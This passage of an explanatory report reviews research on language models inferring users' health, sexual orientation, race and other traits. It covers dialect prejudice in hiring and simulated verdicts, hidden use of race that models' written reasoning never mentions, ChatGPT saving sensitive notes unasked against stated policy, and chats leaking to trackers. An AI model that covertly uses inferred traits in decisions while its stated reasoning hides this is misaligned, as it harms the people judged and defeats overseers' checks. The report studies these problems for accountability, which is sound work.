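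Evidence from ordinary posts is limited. *Finding clues for Alzheimer's disease in online language* (Darchi, Pinter and Sadeh, 2025) compared 20 Reddit users who said they had Alzheimer's with 22 similar users who did not. Those who reported Alzheimer's gave fewer details of specific events and used more past tense and more emotional words. The researchers did not test whether these differences could identify an individual with Alzheimer's. They also seem to have treated more than 4,000 pieces of text as separate observations, which makes a difference between 42 people look more certain than it is.

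People often disclose health information to chatbots directly, for example by asking about their HIV test, which leaves little to infer. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analysed the same donated ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella used, and found personal health information in 21% of 179,057 conversations. The figure is approximate because they used a language model to count.

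### Sexual orientation

The main test of whether a language model can infer sexual orientation is an informal one from 2024. Researchers used 2012 profiles from the dating site OkCupid, where users stated their orientation and wrote short essays about themselves. They gave GPT-3.5 about 300 words of each person's essays and asked whether the writer was straight, bisexual or gay. Most experiments used 300 profiles.

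GPT-3.5 identified sexual orientation correctly 67% of the time, while always answering "straight" would have been right 93% of the time. The same model did well on gender and ethnicity. It got gender right for 86% of the profiles, compared with 50% for always naming the larger group, and ethnicity right for 82%, compared with 60%.

When the model got sexual orientation wrong, it had usually labelled a straight person gay or bisexual. It made 33 mistakes per 100 profiles, but only seven of every 100 writers were not straight, so at least 26 of the mistakes were about straight people. Even if it had identified all seven correctly, about four in five of the people it labelled gay or bisexual would have been straight.

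Even if a model chooses the wrong answer too often, its probabilities can still be informative. To check this, the researchers calculated a Brier score. For each profile, they subtracted 1 from the probability the model gave the correct option, left the other probabilities unchanged, squared them all and added them up. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. For example, if the model gives a straight writer a 60% chance of being straight, 30% of being bisexual and 10% of being gay, the score is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26.

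GPT-3.5 averaged 0.42, worse than the 0.29 that the researchers reported for a baseline that gave every writer the same probabilities, equal to each orientation's share of the population. When they recalibrated the model, adjusting its probabilities to match how often each answer turned out to be right, its score improved to 0.18. On these figures, the essays contained some signal about orientation, but the model's original probabilities were far too confident.

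The two baselines are inconsistent. If 93% of the writers are straight, a forecast that gives everyone the population's shares should score about 0.13, because the expected score is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares, and 0.93² is 0.86. A score of 0.29 would fit a group in which about 83% are straight. The figures may come from different samples. If the 93% is right for both, even the recalibrated model did worse than a forecast that ignored the essays. The test is good evidence that GPT-3.5 guessed minority orientations too often, but it does not settle whether the essays contained usable information about orientation.

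The essays should have made the task easier than ordinary text would, because people on a dating site write to attract partners and the researchers did not remove essays that gave away the author's orientation. They briefly tried a version of GPT-4 from April 2024 and found no clear difference in accuracy. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of a more recent model.

Other evidence suggests that GPT-3.5 is not the only model with this tendency. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) asked four models to invent profiles for people based on their names, including their politics, religion and sexual orientation. GPT-4o mini described 93% of the people with male names and 89% of those with female names as LGBTQ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and Command R+ also described most people as LGBTQ. Three of the four models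 tended to describe men as gay and women as bisexual.

The wording of the request changed the results. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini for a "Baby Boomer" instead of giving it a name, 98% of the profiles were heterosexual, compared with none for a "Millennial". Religion was also skewed, with all four models making most people with typically white names Jewish.

Inventing a character is a different task from judging a real writer. A model that fills in a field called "sexual orientation" for an invented character may favor answers that make characters varied or interesting, or it may have learned that people seldom mention orientation unless it is a minority one. But a system that builds user profiles may have the same field to fill in, often with very little evidence.

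### Criminal history

There appears to be no published study that tests whether a model can tell from ordinary writing who has a criminal record. The closest is *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (Nath, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which studied 2,631 residents of low-security correctional facilities in the American Midwest. As part of their therapy, the residents sent one another short written messages praising good behaviour or correcting bad behaviour. The researchers converted more than 200,000 of these messages into numbers with BERT, an early language model, and used them to predict who would be in prison again within three years. State records showed who had returned.

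Predictions based only on the information available when residents arrived were barely better than chance. Adding the messages raised the AUC to between 0.70 and 0.72, which the researchers describe as comparable to COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool. The messages residents received were about as useful as the ones they wrote, so some of the signal may have come from what their peers had noticed about them, including the rules they had broken.

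The study's ground truth is excellent, but all the residents already had a history of criminal behaviour, so the results cannot show whether a model could distinguish them from people who had never been arrested, let alone do so from a cover letter. Two other lines of research are less relevant than they sound. *Using Social Media to Predict the Future* (2017) reviews attempts to forecast crime from social media, but these predict where crimes will happen, not who has committed one. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) has models judge imaginary defendants from their dialect, which measures the models' prejudice and involves no real criminal records.

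One reason for the gap is a shortage of data. The 2017 review found that limited access to detailed criminal records had confined most published work on crime forecasting to Chicago. Wang and colleagues, who tested whether people could disguise their comments, note that existing collections of chatbot conversations contain no verified information about users' personal attributes.

A proper study would need everyday writing from people with and without criminal records, and their permission to check official files. Merchant and colleagues did the equivalent with medical records. Researchers would have to decide whether to count arrests or only convictions, and how to treat sealed records. They would also have to remove passages that mention prison or probation, or they would be measuring extraction of stated facts rather than inference.

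The hardest part would be showing that the model had inferred anything beyond demographics. Men and people from heavily policed neighbourhoods are more likely to have criminal records, so a model that only guessed sex and neighbourhood would score above chance. The researchers would need to compare their model with a simple predictor that used only sex and neighbourhood, and to report how often the model wrongly flagged people in each group. They would also create a file linking people's writing to their convictions, which would be risky to keep.

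For now, nothing stops an employer from asking a model whether an applicant is likely to have a criminal record, though no one knows how accurate the answer would be.

### The harm of a wrong guess

These guesses can harm people even when they are wrong. An employer who believes that an applicant is depressed may reject her whether or not she is. Where gay men face violence, men wrongly believed to be gay face it too. For this reason, some laws also protect people who are only believed to have a trait.

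A correct guess exposes something the person may have wanted to keep private, but a wrong guess can be harder to deal with. If a system wrongly labels someone mentally ill without telling them, they may never learn why the job offers stopped, and they cannot easily prove that they are well. When a trait is rare, the people labelled wrongly can easily outnumber those labelled correctly.

The mistakes also affect some people more than others. Zaman and Garimella observe that a model reveals the traits of users who fit its assumptions and assigns the rest traits they don't have. Health predictions can have the same problem. Tieleman and colleagues cite a study that trained a model to predict depression scores from white users' Facebook posts. Its predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.39 for white users but only 0.13 for Black users.

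A mistake can also outlast the conversation that caused it. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's memory feature recorded some temporary symptoms as permanent diagnostic traits. For example, if a user asked about a few nights of bad sleep, ChatGPT could save a note that they have insomnia and use it in later conversations.

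## Do models infer and use traits unasked?

In most of the experiments so far, someone asked a model to guess a trait. Models can also infer traits without being asked because of how developers train them.

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous number of texts. It gives every possible next word a probability, and training penalises it by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. Suppose a comment reads "I left my coat in the", and half of the people who write this are British and continue with "boot", while the other half are American and continue with "trunk". A model that cannot tell them apart gives each word 50%, for a penalty of 0.69. If the writer spelled "colour" with a "u" a few sentences earlier, the model can give "boot" 95%, which cuts the penalty to 0.05 when it is right, and to about 0.2 on average if one such writer in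 twenty says "trunk". Telling British writers from American ones improves the predictions even if nobody has labelled the writers, and so does inferring age, religion or illness wherever these affect what people write.

This explains why models become sensitive to traits, but not what form the sensitivity takes. A model might have a general internal pattern for "British writer" that affects many different predictions, or only a large number of separate associations, such as one between "colour" and "boot". A general pattern would be more worrying, because it could also affect answers unrelated to spelling or cars.

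### Probing for the user

In 2024, Fernanda Viégas, Martin Wattenberg and colleagues looked for general patterns of this kind in a chatbot version of Meta's Llama 2. They needed conversations with users whose traits they knew, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 play users of a given age, gender, education level or socioeconomic status. This produced 2,900 to 4,500 conversations for each trait. They trained linear probes on the chatbot's internal activity. For each category, a linear probe multiplies each number in the activity by a learned weight and adds up the results. It then picks the category with the highest total.

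They trained two kinds of probe. One read the model's internal activity after an added prompt about the user, and the other read it at the end of the user's own message. Only the second kind tests what the model encodes about the user without being asked.

| Trait | Chance | Probe, after a prompt about the user | Probe, no such prompt | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
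| Gender | 50% | 94% | 91% | 92% |
| Education | 33% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 97% | 95% | 96% |

The last column comes from a re-analysis by Garg (2026), *How High Is 0.6?*, which trained a classifier on the frequencies of words and letter sequences in the same conversations, without using a language model. The classifier did about as well as the first kind of probe and slightly better than the second. A probe that does no better than this classifier is poor evidence that the model has inferred anything about its user, though Garg points out that the model may still have done so.

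The synthetic conversations probably made the task too easy. When Garg trained the word counter on users played by GPT-3.5 and tested it on users played by Llama 2, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so it had partly learned the style of the model playing the user. It is also suspicious that GPT-4 named the intended age from the conversations only 88% of the time, ten points less often than the probe or the word counter.

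A small test with real users is more informative. Nineteen people chatted with the model while a dashboard showed them the probes' readings, and the probes' average accuracy rose from about 55% to about 80% as the conversations went on. But seeing the readings may have changed how the users wrote, and a classifier that only counted words might also have done well on their messages.

In a talk about the work, Viégas (2024) asked whether the probes had found "a world model or a word model". When a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe for socioeconomic status classifies the user as wealthy, but it could be responding to the user's finances or just to the name of the car. Testing it on messages from a chauffeur who drives someone else's Rolls-Royce would help to show which.

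Researchers can also alter the pattern and check whether the answers change. The dashboard let users correct what the probes showed, such as their level of education. The software then shifted the model's activity in the corresponding direction, which changed the chatbot's replies. The patterns can therefore affect answers, but it is harder to show that they do so in an ordinary conversation, where nobody has altered them.

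### Later work on internal activity

A model's answer when asked what it has inferred about a user is not reliable evidence of what it has inferred. *do llms change their minds about their users and know it*, an informal experiment with a small model, found that the model's internal activity strongly encoded the user's age, but the model tended to answer "child" when asked. Its answers became more accurate when the researchers pushed that activity towards the right age group. Models can also offer guesses that have little to do with the user. *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of what models guess about whoever asked a question, found that on average they guessed about equally often across six subject areas, and it attributes the guesses to the models' default assumptions.

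Researchers have since built more detailed tools. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, trained one model to read another's internal activity and predict its behaviour, which can reveal user attributes that the other model has not mentioned. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces the individual neurons that lead from a user's remark to a model's guess. In one example, the user mentions lifting heavy weights at the gym and then asks for the fact box of an imaginary Wikipedia article about themselves, which forces the model to fill in a gender. The researchers call this set-up relatively contrived, and because it makes the model state a guess, it cannot show what happens when nobody asks for one.

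Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, came closer to observing unasked use. They had GPT-4o write matched conversations on the same topics, with and without hints about the user's race, gender or age. The hints were details such as foods, hobbies and cultural references, and no conversation named the group. Every conversation ended with the same request for five film recommendations. The researchers measured how much the hints changed the tested model's internal activity and the plots of the films it recommended.

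Hints that the user was Black or a child shifted the recommendations of all five models, which were fairly small and open-weight. Hints that the user was white shifted none of them, perhaps because the models already treat a white user as the default. For the Black and child hints, conversations with larger internal changes also tended to have larger changes in recommendations, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.82. This links the internal activity to the output much better than a probe does. But a model could recommend a film about Black history because the user mentioned Kwanzaa, without representing the user's race at all, and some users would welcome that recommendation.

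Internal activity can also change without any visible effect. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a pattern that represents how expert the user is. They took the average activity on sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", subtracted the average on sentences by self-described beginners, and used the difference as a measure of perceived expertise. They then added a stated trait to professional questions ("For reference, I'm a woman") and checked whether the measure moved. It did, in different directions for different models. One small Gemma model from Google gave White and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian ones, while a larger one gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The reading level of the answers hardly varied with race or gender, although it did vary with income. (The evidence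 on race and gender is shaky. A caption in the paper says that the differences between these groups were not significant.)

The expertise pattern matters more when the model makes a decision. When Fuentes and Mueller gave the small Gemma model 111 résumés for an IT job, it decided to hire 50% of the candidates. That share rose to 75% when they pushed the pattern towards "expert" and fell to 25% when they pushed it towards "novice".

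### Dialect, jobs and verdicts

The best-known evidence that an unstated trait can affect decisions is *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, and a translation of each into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", which becomes "I am so happy when I wake up" in the translation. They inserted each text into prompts that did not mention race, such as "A person who says ... tends to be", and compared the probabilities that twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, gave to various continuations. The results were similar when they used 2,000 tweets in each variety that were not translations of each other.

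When the continuations were occupations, the models associated standard English most strongly with jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist. They associated African American English most strongly with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, as well as with music and comedy. Across occupations, the strength of the association with dialect accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige.

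The researchers also simulated two criminal trials in which the defendant's tweet was the only evidence.

| Outcome | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Sentenced to death, rather than life, for murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

In relative terms, speakers of African American English received 11% more convictions and 21% more death sentences. The difference in convictions held for every family of models the researchers could test, and the difference in death sentences held for all but one. Each verdict came from comparing the probabilities of two words, such as "convicted" and "acquitted", with no deliberation, so the percentages would not apply to a real court. They do show that dialect alone shifted the models' decisions in a consistent direction.

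When the researchers asked openly about African Americans, the same models described them favorably. GPT-4's top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious", but for people who wrote in the dialect they were "suspicious", "aggressive" and "loud". Larger models showed less open prejudice but more dialect prejudice. Training on human feedback improved the models' open descriptions of African Americans but had no clear effect on the dialect results. Training models not to disclose traits may therefore not prevent them from using those traits covertly.

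The result for jobs also holds in newer models. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models in early 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with yes-or-no questions about short personal introductions in both varieties. All 19 rated the writer "hireable" less often when the introduction was in African American English, by an average of 31 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant for 14 of them. They also rated the writer as sounding educated 69 points less often. The study used only 15 pairs of introductions, and Törnberg added the dialect features systematically, so they may be denser than in most people's writing.

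Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) found bias in the same direction in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. They had three models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The models rated African American English worse, and the gap grew when they saw both tweets in a pair together, although this was not consistent across versions of Llama. Recruiters who use a model to rank candidates would be asking for that sort of comparison.

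Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, compared how ten open-weight models responded to four varieties of English when asked about prospective tenants, neighbours and roommates. The models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with worse adjectives than standard American English. They preferred standard Nigerian English to standard American English for tenants, but not for roommates. This suggests the models respond to the prestige of a dialect as well as to the group that speaks it.

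Nobody seems to have rerun the simulated trials on newer models, so it is unclear whether the difference in verdicts persists.

### Testing for hidden use from outside

An auditor who suspects that a system uses a trait can test it with pairs of inputs that differ only in a cue to that trait. In a hypothetical audit, the auditor might take 1,000 real résumés, make two copies of each, put a typically Black name on one and a typically white name on the other, and ask the system which candidates to interview.

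| | White name: interview | White name: reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black name: interview | 420 | 90 | 510 |
| Black name: reject | 30 | 460 | 490 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

The system interviews 51% of the candidates with Black names and 45% of those with white names. This six-point gap comes entirely from the 120 résumés whose result changed with the name, which split 90 to 30 in favor of the Black name. If names made no difference, chance would nearly always leave between 45 and 75 on each side.

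The auditor should also submit identical copies of each résumé, because many systems give different results from run to run. If 60 results change between identical copies, 30 in each direction, random variation could explain all 30 of the changes that favoured white names and 30 of the 90 that favoured Black names. That would leave about 60 candidates whose result depended on the name. A gap of zero would not prove that names have no effect, since the system could favour Black names for some jobs and white names for others.

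In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran a test of this kind and found that the result depended heavily on the rest of the prompt. All their prompts told the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, four open-weight models had gaps between groups of less than two points. Adding details about the employer, such as Meta's own description of its culture, raised one model's gap to 11 points. With the same details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of six to nine points. These gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, but came back when the prompt limited them to accepting the top 10% of candidates. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. An auditor who tests a system with a simplified prompt may therefore learn little about how it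 behaves in use.

Results also depend on which cue a study uses. In Törnberg's experiments, all 19 models rated people with Black names slightly more hireable than people with white names, by an average of three points, but rated people who used a Black dialect less hireable. An audit that used only names would miss the large penalty for dialect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names, dialect, chat histories and explicit labels, and finds that conclusions about bias vary with the cue. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) reports that chat histories often lowered models' scores for white users and raised them for Black users, while an explicit statement of race had the reverse effect on two of its tests.

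Auditors can instead compare what happens to real applicants from different groups. This tests the system as the employer uses it, including its response to cues that no auditor would think to vary. But if a system selects 40% of one group and 30% of another for interviews, the gap may reflect differences in experience, and adjusting for experience requires data that outsiders seldom have. Auditors also need to know which group each applicant belongs to, which is feasible for gender but much harder for depression.

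Probes, which only the developer can run on most commercial systems, can reveal a trait that has not yet affected any output. They can also raise false alarms, because a readable trait may play no part in the decision and, as Garg showed, the probe may only be detecting the words in the text. A probe that finds nothing doesn't rule the trait out, because a linear probe detects only patterns that a weighted sum can pick out, and the model may encode the trait another way.

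The easiest method is to read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, but this can miss even large effects. In one of the conditions that Karvonen and Marks tested, Claude 4 Sonnet chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often than otherwise identical white and male ones. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the name. The researchers read the model's reasoning in all these cases and found no mention of race or gender. They also found none in the explanations of three other models, which they searched by keyword and with GPT-4o.

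Reasoning is sometimes more informative than this. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) tested programming help with prompts that described the user. The models mentioned the user's nationality in 30.2% of their reasoning but only 8.6% of their final answers. A model can mention a nationality and then ignore it, so a mention is a reason to run a paired test, and the absence of a mention is very little evidence either way. This matters for anyone who has to prove in court that a trait affected a decision.

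### Deleting the trait

If a model stores race as a pattern in its internal activity, a developer could try to delete the pattern. Karvonen and Marks did this with four open-weight models. They first recorded each model's activity on short synthetic texts about people of different races, averaged it for each group and took the difference between the averages. This gives a direction, u, in the space of the model's activity. Any given activity v has a position along that direction, v·u, which is roughly how "Black" or "white" the model's activity is at that moment. They then moved every position to the midpoint between the two groups, b:

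v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

For example, if the average position is 3 for one group and −1 for the other, the midpoint is 1, and the formula sets everyone's position to 1. The researchers did this for every word at every layer of the model, and repeated it for gender.

In their tests, it reduced the gaps between groups to less than 2.5 points in every case, and usually to less than one. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by half a point or less for two of the models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two.

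The method worked even when the résumés had no names. The researchers added a line saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni network of Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or of Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and deleting the race direction removed most of this preference. This is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college without being asked. Deleting the race direction probably would not have removed a preference based on other differences between the colleges, such as prestige.

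Deletion can still leave proxies behind, because a proxy also carries other information. Suppose that 60% of the applicants from one group and 10% of those from another live in a certain district, and that the model selects people from this district for interviews ten percentage points less often because their commute is long. This lowers the first group's interview rate by six points and the second's by one, which creates a gap of five points even if the model has no information about race. The paired test above would not detect this, because both copies of a résumé have the same address. Deleting the district as well would remove the gap, but it would also remove legitimate information about the commute.

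Some of the trait itself may also remain, because the formula removes only one direction, and a model could encode race along several or in combinations that no single direction captures. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt on two smaller models that removed only about half of the bias and did not generalize well to differently worded prompts. Their own tests covered race (Black and white candidates) and gender (men and women), but not pregnancy, disability or age.

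Yan, Wu and Le also tried deletion on three of the models that they had asked for films. Deletion often reduced a hint's influence more than an instruction to ignore demographics did, and the instruction sometimes increased stereotyping. But when a conversation hinted at two traits, they could delete one and leave the other intact only for some models and traits. A developer would need to do this to make an assistant adapt to a child's age but ignore the child's race.

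## What do deployed systems do with inferred traits?

Outsiders cannot examine the internals of a commercial chatbot as Karvonen and Marks did with open-weight models, so they have to rely on company statements, press reports and external measurements. A company's statement is good evidence of what it has promised, but showing whether it keeps the promise requires measurement.

### What ChatGPT remembers

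ChatGPT saves notes about its users and uses them in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had obtained them from OpenAI under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated them. The histories contained 2,050 of these notes, about 65 of the users. ChatGPT created 96% of the notes without the user asking it to. 28% of the notes contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 52% contained psychological information.

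The 96% figure seems reliable. The researchers searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember" and "store", and found them in only 84 cases. They would have missed requests phrased differently, but probably not many. Zaman and Hoque ran a similar search on 7,051 entries from 766 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, allowing for typing errors and several languages, and got 95%.

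The 28% sounds worse than it is, because the GDPR counts a person's name as personal data. Special category data, the GDPR's list of sensitive kinds such as health and religion, appeared in 7% of the entries. Still, 54% of participants had at least one such entry, and 35% had one about their health. (These figures are rough. GPT-4o did the labelling, and it agreed with the researchers' own labels only 74% of the time.)

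According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT should not save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. But about 140 of the 2,050 entries (7%) were labeled sensitive, and users had asked for only 84 entries of any kind. Unless the labels are badly wrong, ChatGPT saved dozens of sensitive facts without being asked.

"Psychological information" is also a broad label. Nearly three quarters of the entries in this group recorded a desire, which could be any preference or goal, and one noted only that the user had not known what a Gantt chart was. Others were more intimate, such as a note that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family. InternetUA's headline "ChatGPT compiles a psychological profile of every user" (*ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача*, 2026) overstates the data.

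Most of the entries were not inferences at all. The researchers had GPT-4o compare each one with everything the user had written.

| Relation to the user's own words | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Not supported | 4% |

When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved a note that the user likes Nirvana, which GPT-4o rated as weakly supported. Some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. The table covers all the entries, so it does not show how many of the sensitive ones ChatGPT inferred. People often tell chatbots about their health outright, so ChatGPT may have inferred only a few.

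Zaman and Hoque report that 41% of the entries in their audit contained health information, but this figure should be discounted similarly. Their classifier counted facts such as age, gender and occupation when they gave context to a health matter, and these made up 62% of the total. It classified 135 entries, about 2% of the whole, as involving stigmatised conditions such as mental illness, HIV and drug use. One of the researchers' examples, with details altered, records that a user is having outpatient treatment for opioid addiction. In their own trials, ChatGPT did not always show a notification when it saved something.

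OpenAI has since changed the memory system. Zaman and Hoque quote its announcement of "dreaming", a background process that draws on many conversations to build a picture of the user. InternetUA dates the change to January 2026, but Zaman and Hoque's help page for the older system is from about February. Dash and colleagues could trace each of the older notes to the message that prompted it. A summary of hundreds of conversations is harder to check and leaves more room for inference, so the 14% figure may no longer apply.

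### Advertising

Both OpenAI and Meta now use conversations to choose advertisements. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's exchanges with its chatbot, Meta AI, to personalise posts and advertisements on its platforms. In its example, someone who chats about hiking may start to see advertisements for hiking boots. *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) recorded the matching change to Instagram's privacy policy on the same day. MacRumors (2025) reported that users can opt out only by not using the chatbot, and that the change did not apply in the EU or the UK.

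OpenAI started testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. By August the test had expanded to several other countries, including the UK, Brazil and Japan, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The details in the table come from the two companies' own statements, including OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*.

| | ChatGPT | Meta |
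|---|---|---|
| What affects the choice of advertisement | The current chat and, if personalisation is on, past chats, memory and reactions to earlier advertisements | Chats with Meta AI, alongside other activity on Meta's apps |
| Sensitive topics named | Personal health, mental health, politics | Health, religious views, sexual orientation, political views, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs, trade union membership |
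| What the company promises | No advertisements near conversations on these topics | No use of these topics to show advertisements |

OpenAI also states that advertisers never see anyone's chats or memories and receive only totals, such as the number of clicks.

OpenAI's promise covers where an advertisement appears. These statements do not rule out that a saved note about a user's diabetes could affect the advertisements in a later chat about holidays. Meta's promise does cover the choice of advertisement, but only for conversations about a sensitive topic, and many conversations reveal a trait without being about it. A request for kosher recipes, for example, is about food but can reveal the user's religion. A filter that blocked only explicitly sensitive topics would also have missed most of the Facebook Likes that Kosinski and colleagues found useful for predicting traits.

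To keep advertisements out of sensitive chats, OpenAI also has to identify those chats, for example by classifying a user's discussion of their depression as a conversation about mental health.

*OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI's rules for ads in ChatGPT had changed four times since March. Health and finance companies can now advertise if they meet OpenAI's criteria, but their ads still can't appear next to personal health conversations. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that OpenAI's privacy policy in the EU requires the user's consent for personalised ads, which can draw on earlier chats. For generic ads, which use the current chat, location, time of day and type of device, OpenAI relies on its "legitimate interest" instead.

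Advertisers can also target people using their own data. InternetUA's *ChatGPT може таргетувати рекламу за номером телефону та email* (2026), which relays reporting by 404 Media and Gizmodo, describes a tool that lets an advertiser upload at least 25,000 email addresses or phone numbers and show advertisements to the ChatGPT users among them. OpenAI does not tell the advertiser who matched, but the advertiser could choose whom to list based on traits it has inferred from shopping records or other data.

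These descriptions come mostly from the companies, and outsiders have only begun to check them. For example, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees advertisements on the free and low-cost plans.

### Chats that reach outside trackers

Researchers have measured in more detail what chatbot sites share with outside companies. Like most websites, these sites load trackers, which are scripts from companies such as Google and Meta that record what visitors do. For *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and recorded the traffic that left the browser. Seventeen of the chatbots shared some information with at least one outside company, and fifteen shared the web address or identifier of the conversation. Three (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable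 text from both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets a site's owner replay what visitors saw and did. Private chat modes, where available, greatly reduced the tracking.

In *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues tested 42 chatbots in May 2026, including 17 built for education, health or legal advice. Twenty-one of the 42 sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent the user's prompts word for word. Some of the health chatbots passed on a message about feeling anxious and having trouble sleeping, and some of the legal ones passed on questions about the user's immigration status.

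The titles seem to leak largely by accident. Trackers routinely read a page's title, which on a shop's website might be "Men's Running Shoes". A chatbot titles each page with a short summary of the conversation, so the same script collects a summary of what the user asked. The researchers examined nine of the general-purpose chatbots more closely. Six leaked a title or prompt as soon as the user submitted a question, and all nine did so when the user went back to an earlier chat. Jazlan and colleagues sent each chatbot only a single prompt, so they would have missed the leaks that happen when a user returns to a chat.

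Many of the chatbots also sent the trackers information that identified the user. For 15 of the 21, a single company received both the conversation and the user's email address, although it could not always link the two with certainty. Some chatbots hashed the address, replacing it with a scrambled code, but a company that already has the address can compute the same code and match it. The legal chatbot AI Lawyer sent both Meta and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, requests that each contained the title and a form of the email address.

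ChatGPT, one of the 21, sent titles to Meta and email addresses to Google when OpenAI was already promising to keep conversations private from advertisers. The promise may not strictly have covered the titles, because Meta received them as the operator of a tracking tool and not as a company advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI has since removed the trackers, xAI has removed them from its chatbot Grok, and TheLawGPT fixed its leak after the researchers reported it.

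Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues extended the work to phones in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*. Six of nine services on the web, and three of eight on Android, disclosed conversation URLs, titles, prompts or screenshots. Several services also let anyone with a conversation's URL open it, so a tracker that received only the URL could have read the whole exchange.

Bekos and colleagues accepted all cookies and tested from the United States, so advertising companies may receive less data from people who live elsewhere or decline cookies. They also tracked data only until it left the browser, so they could show that advertising companies receive text that reveals sensitive traits, but not whether those companies add the traits to a profile or discard the text.

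### Predicting age and detecting crises

Some systems infer sensitive facts to protect people. OpenAI predicts which ChatGPT users are under 18 and shows them no advertisements. It says the prediction uses the user's stated age, the age of the account, usual times of use, patterns of use over time and the general topics discussed. It gives no error rate with this list. Suppose one user in ten is a minor and the system is right about 90% of minors and 90% of adults. Half of the people it treated as minors would then be adults. Missing a few advertisements does them no harm, but they would mind more if the same prediction also limited what the chatbot will discuss, or if they had to hand over an identity document to correct it.

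Laws increasingly push companies to make such predictions. Since December 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. It also forbids platforms from making government ID the only way to prove age, and its regulator accepts inferring age from a user's behaviour as one method. Britain's Online Safety Act requires "highly effective" age checks for pornography, and the methods its regulator accepts include estimating age from a user's face or from the other services where they have used their email address.

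Some laws require AI systems to detect suicide risk. Since November 2025, New York has required companies that offer AI companions to have a protocol for detecting when users express suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves, and for referring them to crisis services. A California law in force since January 2026 also requires companion chatbots to make such referrals. Both laws refer to what a user expresses. The risk is stated when someone writes "I want to kill myself", but a system has to infer it when someone mentions that they are giving away their possessions and have found a home for the dog. A privacy law that banned every inference about health would make it illegal to act on the second message, even though a warning might matter just as much there.

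Detecting people at risk of suicide is hard because they are a very small share of users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Even if a detector caught 99% of these people and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else, just 13% of the users it flagged would be correctly flagged. That is good enough for showing a helpline number, which does little harm to the other 87%, but it would be a poor basis for calling the police.

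### Hiring, insurance and immigration

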